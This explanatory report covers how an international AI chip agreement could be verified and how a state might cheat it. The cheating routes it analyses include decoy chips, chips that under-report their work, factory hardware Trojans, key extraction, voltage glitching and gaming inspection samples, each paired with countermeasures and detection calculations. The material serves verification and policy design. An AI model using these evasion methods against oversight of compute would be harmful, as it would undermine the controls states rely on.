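# Cheating on an AI chip agreement: substituted chips or hidden clusters?

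## What would an agreement on AI chips check, and what are the two ways to cheat?

An agreement on AI chips would be a treaty or looser deal in which governments limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence and let others check the hardware to confirm the limits are kept. That hardware is mostly AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Researchers usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

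Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, often far more, working together for months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the American policy institute RAND, set the threshold for monitoring at about that level. They call a use of computing power "large-scale" if it would take thousands of high-end chips several months. They add that an agreement could start much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development had nearly reached that scale by early 2025. Above the threshold, states could agree on many kinds of rule, such as a limit on the computation used in one training run, compulsory safety tests before release, or a halt on any model whose risks nobody can manage. Checking any of these rules involves largely the same work. The verifier (the party that checks compliance) has to find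 out which models, data and code the chips ran, and can then apply the test the rule calls for.

Baker and colleagues considered monitoring electricity or algorithms but preferred chips, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms and data take up hardly any space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain for chips is narrow, whereas developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that powerful AI will most likely kill everyone if companies build it under present conditions.

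Chips get faster and algorithms need less computation each year, so Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while states prepare defences.

### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026 no international agreement limits AI chips or AI training. The nearest thing is a set of talks between the United States and China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November the channel was not yet working, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

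Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As Bessent describes it, the agreement covers how armies use AI, not chips or training. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

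Two other recent commitments are less like a chip agreement than they sound. In the ten-country declaration that VOA covered in November, the signatories, which do not include China, promised joint action against the smuggling of AI technology but set no caps. Leading AI companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but this is domestic self-regulation.

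Researchers have proposed much more. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October working paper that calls for a halt of about ten years in the production of chips that can train new models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training.

Research on whether states could verify any of this is young. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development before they could be used. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,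 November 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of testing.

### Who checks whom, and what a state declares

Technical papers call the party under inspection the "Prover", which in an international agreement is the inspected state. If two rivals made an agreement, each could inspect the other. Nuclear arms control has precedents for both direct and third-party inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) acts as a third party for many states. Verification only detects violations. The IAEA refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and an AI verifier would probably do something similar.

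Checking starts from a declaration, the inspected state's own report. Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, organisations with large amounts of AI computing power would declare what they own and how they use it. The record of use would contain model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training and usage data, training code, and technical details such as intermediate results. Because these are an AI company's most valuable secrets, the scheme depends on technology that lets a verifier test the material but reveals only a narrow result, such as pass or fail.

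Lists of what a state owns are less sensitive, although an enemy could use one to choose targets. The superpowers accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker and colleagues consider a registry of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. Anyone worried about swapped chips would want one, because inspectors can't tell from a list of clusters which individual chips should be in the racks.

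### The four subgoals

A state can declare work that breaks the rules, or it can leave work out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues split each of these possibilities in two, which gives four subgoals for the verifier:

- 1A: the chips did the work that the state declared.
- 1B: the declared work, taken as accurate, obeys the rules. A state might openly declare the release of a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval.
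- 2A: the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- 2B: no undeclared large clusters exist, whether inside a known data centre, at a site of their own, or scattered over many small sites under one owner.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. If one fails, a state could cheat even though the other three hold. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could combine a little spare capacity from declared clusters with a little from hidden ones, staying under the threshold for each while exceeding the overall threshold. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part at half that level.

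Subgoal 2A calls for compute accounting, which means checking that the work declared for a cluster adds up to what its chips did. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over thirty days. If the verifier can match 6.9 million of them to declared work, a violation could have used at most the remaining 300,000, equal to about 400 chips running full time. This calculation requires the verifier to know how many chips the cluster holds and how much each of them can do.

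### Checks inside the chip and outside it

On-chip verification relies on features inside the accelerator. It starts with secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved system software. If the chip also holds a private cryptographic key that its owner can neither read nor overwrite, that software can sign a record of each job, confirming that a given model came from given code and data. Baker and colleagues call these records workload certificates and would use them for 1A, 1B and 2A. Signatures could also confirm a chip's location, because delays in the signals it exchanges with servers around the world show roughly where it is. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the result. On-chip verification gives the most direct view of what a chip computes, but the verifier must trust records from the hardware under suspicion, and such features have a poor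 security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Chipmakers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and the group calculates that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Off-chip verification uses devices separate from the AI chips. Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, and analog sensors log physical quantities such as power draw. The verifier can also re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Engineers can add some of these devices to existing data centres and design them for security alone. But the devices infer a chip's activity from outside, which limits their precision, and tight error margins might require a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices in total.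 A tap that caught all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced parts of the cluster. To re-run a job faithfully, the verifier may also want accelerators of the same type as the inspected state's, and Baker and colleagues note that a hardware backdoor (a hidden function built into the chip) could corrupt that test too. To counter this, the state could convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware.

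Both approaches assume that nobody has interfered with the equipment. A tamper-evident device shows a trace if someone opens or alters it. A tamper-proof device prevents the interference, or destroys its own secrets when it happens. Tamper evidence is easier to achieve but only works if someone checks for it, so Baker and colleagues pair it with inspections of a random sample. They also count switching off a security feature as tampering. For tamper-proofing, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure and could destroy the chip if it detected an intrusion. Such designs are still proposals.

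Much of the work on 2B relies on chain of custody, a checked record of where each chip is and who holds it from factory to destruction, rather than on computation. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors verify random samples, perhaps with the help of cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge. Chips sold before an agreement began would be harder to track, since somebody would have to reconstruct their history. The low-tech version needs no new inventions. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, examine them for tampering and install cameras, and says they could start almost immediately if states let them in. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could contribute to all four subgoals.

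### Substitution, hidden clusters and a third route

A hidden cluster is a set of undeclared chips, at one site or several, that someone uses together for AI work. It directly undermines 2B. The state leaves its declared chips alone, so inspectors at the declared sites can find everything in order for years. Evidence of the cluster has to come from elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the obvious places to look: satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records, large payments and informants. It also gives a way to evade each one, such as putting the data centre underground or inside a power plant.

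Substitution means putting a counterfeit or covertly modified chip in place of a declared one. A counterfeit is a chip whose markings misidentify it. A modified chip may be the genuine product, or come from the genuine factory, but with an alteration the verifier doesn't know about. A decoy is anything placed in a declared rack so that the genuine chip can be used elsewhere. It might be an elaborate counterfeit or a dead board with the right label, depending on how closely inspectors look.

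These swaps damage different parts of the framework. A modified chip that signs false workload certificates corrupts the evidence for 1A. One that does more computing than it reports corrupts 2A, because the accounting starts from the wrong total. Both tricks work best where the verifier relies on on-chip records, and less well against power meters and network taps, which don't depend on those records. A decoy keeps the inspectors' count correct while the real accelerator joins an undeclared cluster, so this swap falls under 2B. The cheating state must then conceal both the fake in the rack and the cluster where the real chip went. Substitution used this way is one means of supplying a hidden cluster, alongside smuggling or undeclared production.

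The most useful substitute also depends on the rule. Under the inference-only proposal, a cheating state would want a chip that can train models but passes inspection as one that cannot. It could then train models in its declared data centres, without a secret building. Defending against any of these swaps requires chip-level assurance, meaning all the measures that show a given chip is genuine and unaltered.

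Besides substituting chips or hiding clusters, a state can cheat by running forbidden work on genuine, declared chips and lying about it. It might describe a training run as inference (the everyday running of a finished model), supply records of a computation that never happened, or use declared clusters for undeclared jobs. These lies attack 1A and 2A, and a state that declares its work honestly but hides a forbidden property of the data or model attacks 1B. This method needs no counterfeiters, smugglers or secret site. Neither chip counts nor satellite images would expose it, because every chip is real and in its declared location. The verifier would have to rely on re-running samples of the declared work, on compute accounting, and on staff willing to talk.

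## What would a state gain by substituting declared chips?

The gain from a substitute chip depends on what the verifier trusts the chip to do. A verifier might only check that the chip is in its rack, rely on the chip's own record of its work, or ignore that record and measure the site with separate devices. A state could respond with a decoy, a working chip that misreports its work, or a strong chip that carries the identity of a weaker one.

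| What the verifier relies on | Decoy | Chip that misreports its work | Strong chip under a weaker identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count of chips and their identities | One genuine chip freed for use elsewhere | Nothing, because nobody reads its reports | Undeclared capacity on site |
| The chip's own reports or limits | A freed chip, if the decoy can sign as the original would | Unreported work on site | Unreported work, if the chip logs hours and not operations |
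| Separate network taps and power meters | A freed chip, but its declared work and power draw go missing | Almost nothing | Some extra work, with little chance of getting the results out |

### When inspectors only count

In the simplest scheme, inspectors visit declared data centres, count the accelerators and check their identities against a registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms, rates physical inspection as deployable today and a chip registry as achievable in the near term. An agreement signed soon would probably rely on both.

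Each decoy that passes such an inspection frees one genuine accelerator. The decoy only has to look right and, if inspectors scan for an electronic identity, return the right number.

A state may have little reason to substitute declared chips if inspectors only count them. Inspectors who only count can't tell a forbidden training run from a weather forecast, so the state could do the forbidden work on its genuine chips in the declared building. Decoys become worthwhile when the agreement restricts the chips themselves, for instance by capping how many a state may operate. If a halt on AI development put a million accelerators into sealed storage, each dummy in a crate would give the state a working chip that it otherwise couldn't use.

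A state can gain undeclared computing capacity by declaring strong chips as weaker ones if the verifier calculates capacity by multiplying the number of chips by the performance on the label. If a state declares 100,000 chips as H100s but each does the work of one and a half, the site's real capacity is 150,000 H100e. The undeclared 50,000 H100e use a building, electricity and cooling that the state has already declared. Baker and colleagues discuss false specifications for cases where the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones or, for a precise answer, taking some apart, scanning the layers and measuring the clock speed.

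### When the chips report their own work

If the verifier adds up the chips' own records, the state has a reason to keep the substitute working. If an altered chip does ten units of work and reports nine, the state can use the unreported unit as it likes. The chip stays in its declared rack and runs on declared electricity, so this form of cheating needs no second site.

The difficulty of making such a chip depends on where the counter is. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power draw. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. A sturdier design would put a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. That leaves only one boundary to harden, but an attacker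 would need to break only that one. Other designs spread thousands of small metering circuits across the chip, which adds redundancy but leaves each circuit physically exposed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

The state might not have to alter every chip. Baker and colleagues consider a cluster in which some accelerators keep signed records and others lack the recording software. The unrecorded chips could exchange data and run jobs that never appear on a certificate. To counter this, each compliant chip could require a certificate from its neighbours, or the cluster's controlling processor could list every chip that took part in a job.

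Decoys are less useful here than under a simple count, because a dead board has no private key to sign with. The state would have to extract the key from the genuine chip or forward the verifier's queries to that chip at its new location. If the verifier also times the replies, the delay limits how far away that location can be. The signed records must also show as much work as a busy accelerator would do.

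A state could still gain by declaring a strong chip as a weaker one if the chip's records give only hours of use. The verifier would multiply those hours by the weaker chip's speed and underestimate the work done. If the chip accurately counts every operation, the total includes the extra work.

### Chips that lock

An on-chip feature can limit work as well as record it. A compliance-locked chip either blocks forbidden work or slows down drastically unless it regularly receives confirmation that its owner is following the rules. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

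Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit-level design in which thousands of small "security blocks" sit among a chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. To get permission to run, a block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and tops up an allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on, and the block stops its part of the chip whenever the allowance is zero. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

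Compliance locks would reduce the value of the chips a state frees by using decoys, because a genuine accelerator in a secret building would stop working once its allowance ran out, even if nobody had found the building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat compliance-locking as a defence against hidden clusters.

The protection has gaps. In Petrie's design, the chip's owner relays the licence request, and the licence doesn't establish where the chip is. An authoriser who believed the chip was still in its declared rack would presumably keep renewing the licence, so the scheme also needs a check on the chip's location or the work it is doing. Chips made before the locks would work anywhere. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers would still have to find clusters of these older chips, and the chip factories, by other means.

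Rival states may also refuse to give each other an off-switch. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the inspected state issues its own licences from a small set of chips, and the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would learn of every licence but couldn't block any. A hidden cluster would then either stop working or leave a record of its requests.

### When separate devices watch the site

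A state gains almost nothing by falsifying a chip's records if the verifier relies on network taps and power meters instead. Cankaya's June 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Taps on the links that connect a group of servers to the outside compute hashes, short fingerprints of the data that don't reveal its contents. The taps send only these hashes to the verifier, and the inspected state keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the state must enter the matching data into an isolated computing environment inside its own data centre, where both sides' machines re-run the declared work. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the state fails the test. If the work doesn't reproduce, an investigation follows.

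A decoy produces no results to re-run, so any results the state attributes to it must come from a genuine chip or be forged well enough to pass the re-run. Cankaya considers seals and hard-to-copy chip identities helpful but not sufficient alone against counterfeits, because full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely soon, if ever. The system therefore also needs guards or cameras to record who enters the building and which devices they handle, which would make it harder to carry genuine chips out.

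Power metering is least reliable when a state declares a strong chip as a weaker one. One accounting method that Baker and colleagues outline estimates a chip's work by multiplying the electricity it uses by the number of operations it can do per unit of energy. If the chip is newer and more efficient than its label indicates, the verifier multiplies by too low a number and underestimates the work.

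Taps work better because they can limit what leaves the site. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes routing all traffic through a device that records cryptographic commitments to it. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the inspected state must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less room the traffic has for the results of undeclared work.

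Suppose one kilobyte per second of outgoing data remained unexplained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and would take nearly 32 years to leak out at that rate. A short text answer would take about a second. So the limit would be far more effective at preventing a state from smuggling out a secretly trained model than a few valuable answers.

These limits only hold if the servers have no other connection to the outside. Cankaya's system would also leave the links between chips inside each group untapped, because they carry far more data and are more expensive to tap. A state that wanted to cheat would probably target the taps rather than the accelerators. It would then have to make the verifier's device produce plausible fingerprints, because a tap that stopped producing them would alert the verifier. Cankaya presents the system as a working draft,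 and many of its parts still need testing.

### A million chips, one in ten replaced

If a state declared 1,000,000 accelerators and replaced 10% of them with decoys, it would free 100,000 genuine chips, far more than the thousands that count as large-scale.

The declared site must still appear to deliver its full output. A million chips can supply 720 million chip-hours over thirty days, but the 900,000 that remain can supply only 648 million. The shortfall doesn't matter if inspectors only count chips. If they use compute accounting, the state can't show what work was done in 72 million chip-hours, and to the verifier this looks the same as a secret training run on site.

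The state could make up the loss by getting about 11% more work out of each remaining chip. This may be feasible because, according to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and training runs commonly reach about 50%. If the verifier assumes 50% and the state secretly reaches 55.6%, then 900,000 chips do the work expected of a million. The verifier could assume a higher figure to be safe, but then honest states with ordinary engineers might be unable to account for all their chip-hours.

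The state could also declare work that nobody did. Baker and colleagues list several ways to inflate a declaration: claiming the same job many times, padding code with computations that have no effect, or declaring outputs that could have been predicted with less computing. The verifier could look for duplicates and require that intermediate results also be reproducible. Padded code seems the hardest to catch. The state could instead report the decoys as idle, but an inspector might ask to see one run. If the freed chips did the declared work at their new location, the state would have gained nothing.

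The state would also have to hide the shortfall in electricity use. At 700 watts each, the rated maximum of an H100 in its most common server form, the missing chips would have drawn 70 megawatts. A meter on the whole building can't distinguish computing from any other load, so a state willing to waste the power could make up the difference. If each server or chip had its own meter, the state would have to imitate the changing power draw expected from the declared job.

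A state with enough spare computing capacity to hide 100,000 decoys may not need them. If its engineers can beat the verifier's estimate of efficiency by 11%, it could leave every genuine chip in place and use the spare tenth of the chips' time for undeclared work. Decoys are better only if the state wants to do that work away from network taps, cameras and staff who might disclose it.

The freed chips also need a new site with 70 megawatts of power, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers, as well as a building, network equipment and staff who will keep the secret. Using decoys frees chips for a hidden cluster without smuggling or a secret factory, but the state still has to build the cluster and hide it. A state that smuggled in its chips would need the same kind of site, but it wouldn't also have 100,000 fakes in racks that inspectors are entitled to open.

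### One alteration, a whole fleet

Substitution would be a more serious concern if on-chip reporting or locking became the main safeguard, because a state might not have to tamper with chips one at a time. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised semiconductor laboratories couldn't plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips individually. The greater danger is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because it spreads through an entire production run. Every altered chip would arrive at the data centre properly declared and with a valid identity.

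Under-reporting would benefit the state much more than decoys. If all million chips under-reported their work by 10%, the state would gain the equivalent of 100,000 chips without fakes, missing output or a second site. If they under-reported by half, it would gain the equivalent of 500,000. Under-reporting on this scale could replace a hidden cluster, whereas decoys can only supply chips to one.

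Petrie's thousands of security blocks force an attacker to defeat each chip many times over, but they offer limited protection here because a designer has to build in a bypass only once. Petrie mainly considers a private group with about a billion dollars that tries to unlock chips covertly. The paper treats an attack by a state as a more ambitious case and acknowledges that states may take part in designing and making the chips. Under an international agreement, an attack by a state would be the normal case. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, taking apart a sample of finished chips, and using several kinds of security block so that one weakness doesn't defeat them all.

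Some fleet-wide failures would not require altering any chip. Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie therefore proposes splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. A state might also discover a flaw in the genuine design. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the hardware security technologies of Intel and AMD. A state could look for such flaws in private, on its own copies of the chip, and use one only when it worked reliably.

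A state has a much better chance of doing this if its own companies design its chips, and both the United States and China have such companies. A state that buys its accelerators from a rival's companies can't easily change the design, though it can still search for flaws. The slow spread of new hardware wouldn't protect the verifier much, because locked or self-reporting chips would all be new, and a state could build in a backdoor from the first batch.

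But a backdoor of this kind works only as long as the verifier relies solely on the chips' own reports. A million accelerators that report half their work still use electricity for all of it, which a separate power meter would measure. Under-reporting by 10% would be harder to spot. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, and Baker and colleagues expect significant error margins for accounting by power draw. Even so, rough meters would limit a state with a flawless backdoor to hiding only as much work as falls within the meters' margin of error.

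## What would substitution cost, and how would inspectors catch it?

A state can alter chips one at a time after they leave the factory, or it can change the design or manufacturing process so that every chip comes out altered. Altering chips one at a time means repeating delicate work thousands of times, and the altered chips differ from their neighbours. A change at the factory happens only once and leaves no normal chips of the same model for comparison. Random sampling works well against chips altered one at a time, but it can catch a change at the factory only if the inspectors' test is able to detect that change.

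### Altering chips one at a time

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software. They might modify poorly protected firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the hardware. With commercially available equipment, they can infer secret keys from small variations in a chip's power draw, or disturb its voltage during a licence check so that the check goes wrong. States with specialised laboratories can also open the chip's package, probe its wiring directly, and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, a fine stream of charged particles that cuts or deposits material.

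An agreement between governments has to deal with state-level attackers. Ansari argues that even a state's physical attacks "do not scale" but doesn't estimate how much work they would take. Petrie's off-switch design allows a rough estimate. An attacker who had to disable most of the 10,000 security blocks on a chip would need at least 5,000 edits. At an optimistic one minute per edit, one chip would take 83 hours. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and editing that many would take about 95 years of machine time. Petrie points out that the features on the newest chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

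That estimate applies to a chip nobody has built yet. On a chip with a single security processor, an attacker might need only a few edits, or none if the processor's code has a flaw.

Making a decoy requires no laboratory. If a technician needed an hour to prepare and install each fake, 100,000 fakes would take about 50 working years, or roughly three months for 200 people. The state could easily afford the labour. The larger problem is that 200 people would know about the fraud, and inspectors might interview any of them.

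Decoys quickly get more expensive as inspections improve. A dead board with the right label fails as soon as someone switches it on. A state with its own factories might make a working replica, but one good enough to pass a performance test would itself be useful in the hidden cluster.

### Why the chip's own security isn't enough

If chips reliably detected and reported tampering, inspectors could rely on those reports instead of examining the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that present AI chips can do this, partly because of the record of similar products. One security expert they interviewed said researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component dedicated to protecting keys) they got hold of. Researchers have also found failures in secure boot on products from Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia. But publicly known methods for getting around secure boot on iPhones now work only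 on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies build these chips. Academic experts told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When Baker's group wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, about the price of three H100s, even for a critical hardware flaw. Nvidia's AI chips also had no region used only for security and relied on a processor that did other work too. Customers mostly pay for speed, and adding security often makes a chip slower or delays its release.

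Other problems would remain no matter who was in charge. The inspected state may design the chips, and it certainly controls the building they run in. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100's security features were meant for cloud computing, where customers share machines, and don't protect the processor's operation from physical attack. Ansari adds that people who work on such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Under an agreement, the likely attacker would be the chip's owner, who would have years of private access to it.

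Petrie's blocks are not yet a full solution either. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room once designers add defences against power analysis and voltage attacks. Judging by smartcards and payment terminals, those defences use space and power that the proposal leaves out.

Ansari therefore proposes a lower standard for states than for firms and private groups. For firms and private groups, breaking the protection should cost more than complying. An attack by a state need only leave evidence that someone can find later by opening the chip, cutting through it or spotting an inconsistency in the registry.

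### Changing every chip at the factory

Ansari's argument about scale doesn't apply to a change at the design stage or in the factory.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, showed how small a hardware Trojan, a malicious alteration to a chip's circuits, can be. Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. The researchers swapped two cells in one version of a small processor's layout and three in another. The processor then treated every program as having the highest level of privilege, so any program could read secret keys or get around secure boot. On-chip verification would rely on similar privilege checks to protect the keys that sign a chip's records.

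The researchers worked on layout files and didn't manufacture the altered processor. They admit that this crude version would become obvious once an ordinary program tried to access something it shouldn't. A Trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swaps, giving inspectors more to find.

Keeping such a change secret may be harder than making it. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to the design of an existing chip. Software enforces the approvals, several layers of staff sign off, the process leaves a paper trail, and the company tests chips for anomalies. But in Dorschel and colleagues' attack model, one person with access to the layout files could make the swaps, and the normal production process would carry them through. An outsider could do the same by intercepting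 the files on their way to the factory.

One claim comes from a single interview and the other is an assumption about the attacker, so neither is based on a documented case. Both could be true, since tampering with the files before production starts avoids the procedure for changing an existing chip. A government that controls the chip company can order the company's staff to approve the change anyway, but the engineers would still know what they signed, and an inspector could ask for the documents.

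A factory-wide change adds almost nothing to production costs if the state makes it before producing the first chip. But the state has to commit early, possibly years before it needs the hidden capacity, and it can't remove the alteration from chips already in use. Because every chip has the same alteration, inspectors need to find it in only one to expose the whole fleet.

### How many chips do inspectors need to check?

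Suppose a state has substituted a share f of its declared chips, and the inspectors' test catches a substitute with probability d. A randomly chosen chip is a substitute with probability f, so a single check exposes the cheating with probability f·d and misses it with probability 1 − f·d. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − f·d)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

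**1 − (1 − f·d)^n**

To reach 95%, inspectors need roughly 3 ÷ (f·d) checks. The exact numbers for several cases are:

| Share of chips substituted (f) | Chance that a check catches a substitute (d) | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 29 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 598 |

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, which matters only when the fleet is very small. If 10% of the chips are substitutes and the test is perfect, inspectors need 29 checks whether the fleet has 1,000 chips or a million. They need 25 for a fleet of 100, because each genuine chip they rule out noticeably raises the chance that any remaining chip is a substitute.

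Still, a large fleet helps a state that wants a fixed number of chips rather than a fixed share. A state that needs only 5,000 freed accelerators would have to take 0.5% of a fleet of one million, and inspectors with a perfect test would need 598 checks. In a fleet of ten million, they would need 5,990. Verifiers would therefore have to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate and set the sample size to match.

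The chance of detection also grows with each round of checks while the decoys stay in their racks. If 10% of the chips are decoys and the test is perfect, ten random checks a month have a 65% chance of finding at least one decoy in the first month and a 96% chance by the end of the third.

Even destructive checks would be cheap compared with the value of the fleet. At $30,000 per chip, taking apart 299 chips would destroy about $9 million of hardware, and taking apart 2,995 would destroy about $90 million, not counting laboratory work. A fleet of a million such chips would be worth $30 billion.

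False alarms can make these figures misleading. If a test wrongly flags one genuine chip in 1,000, a round of 299 checks on an honest fleet has a 26% chance of raising at least one alarm, and a round of 2,995 has a 95% chance. One flagged chip would then be weak evidence of cheating. Inspectors would have to check any chip flagged by the quick test with a more reliable one, such as a teardown.

The formula also assumes that inspectors miss alterations at random, so another check could succeed where the first failed. This is reasonable when dirt on a sample or a poor image hid the alteration, but not when the alteration looks exactly like the genuine circuit under the inspectors' microscope. Then d is zero, and checking every chip in the fleet would find nothing.

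When a factory alters every chip, f is 100% and d often moves towards 0 or 1. A test that can detect the alteration needs only a few chips from each production run. If it can't detect the alteration in the first chip, it probably can't in the thousandth either. A test's average success rate across many different alterations is therefore a poor guide to how much repeating it would help detect any one of them.

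### Giving inspectors a random sample

The formula holds only if every declared chip can be selected and the state can't change a chip between the selection and the check. Inspectors would need a registry of each chip's identity and exact position, a way to draw numbers the state can't predict, and the right to go straight to the chips they draw.

A short warning is enough to defeat the sample. If the state learned the 29 numbers an hour ahead, it would only need to put genuine chips back in place of the three or so decoys in the sample. Inspectors would then find no fakes, even though 10% of the fleet would still be fake.

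The same trick can work with whole buildings. Imagine ten sites, each with 100,000 chips, of which 10% are decoys. If inspectors announce each visit a week ahead, the state could keep 10,000 genuine chips ready and move them to whichever site comes next. It would need only a tenth of the chips that the decoys stand in for. Each move would interrupt the hidden cluster's work, so frequent inspections would slow that work even when they found nothing.

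To stop a cheater from moving genuine chips to a site before an inspection, inspectors could halt all chip movement at every site before announcing which one they will visit, or seal racks and check the seals later. Tamper-evident cameras, like the IAEA's, and hard-to-copy chip identities would also help. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check a data centre's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, which would be convenient places to keep the spare genuine chips.

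Honest states have reasons to resist inspection. Removing an accelerator during a long training run may interrupt it, and a teardown reveals design secrets to whoever examines the chip. A state may also want to close some racks to foreign inspectors because those racks do military work. But if it can exempt 10% of its racks, it can put all its decoys there, and no number of checks on the other racks will find them. Baker and colleagues propose that the state's own representatives accompany inspectors, as they do in nuclear arms control, and mention that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

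Both sides would need to watch a chip chosen for teardown all the way to the laboratory, since the state could swap it in transit or later accuse the inspectors of swapping it.

### What the tests can find

An identity check is the quickest test. The inspector reads the chip's number or sends it a random message to sign with a private key. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has manufacturer-fused keys. This test always catches a dead board but never an altered chip that kept its key. It is also weaker if the state's own company made the chip, because whoever generated the keys may have kept copies. Another possible identifier is a physical unclonable function, which uses the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in each chip, but Ansari reports that the security of these functions needs more research.

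Inspectors can also test the chip's performance. Timing a standard set of calculations and comparing the results with those from a known chip should expose a weaker processor labelled as a stronger one. Baker and colleagues describe a memory test for whole clusters that might also work here. The verifier loads enough random data to fill the memory, then checks that the cluster can return it. A fake with too little memory would fail. Performance tests are much less useful for catching a strong chip disguised as a weak one, because its firmware can detect the test and slow the chip down.

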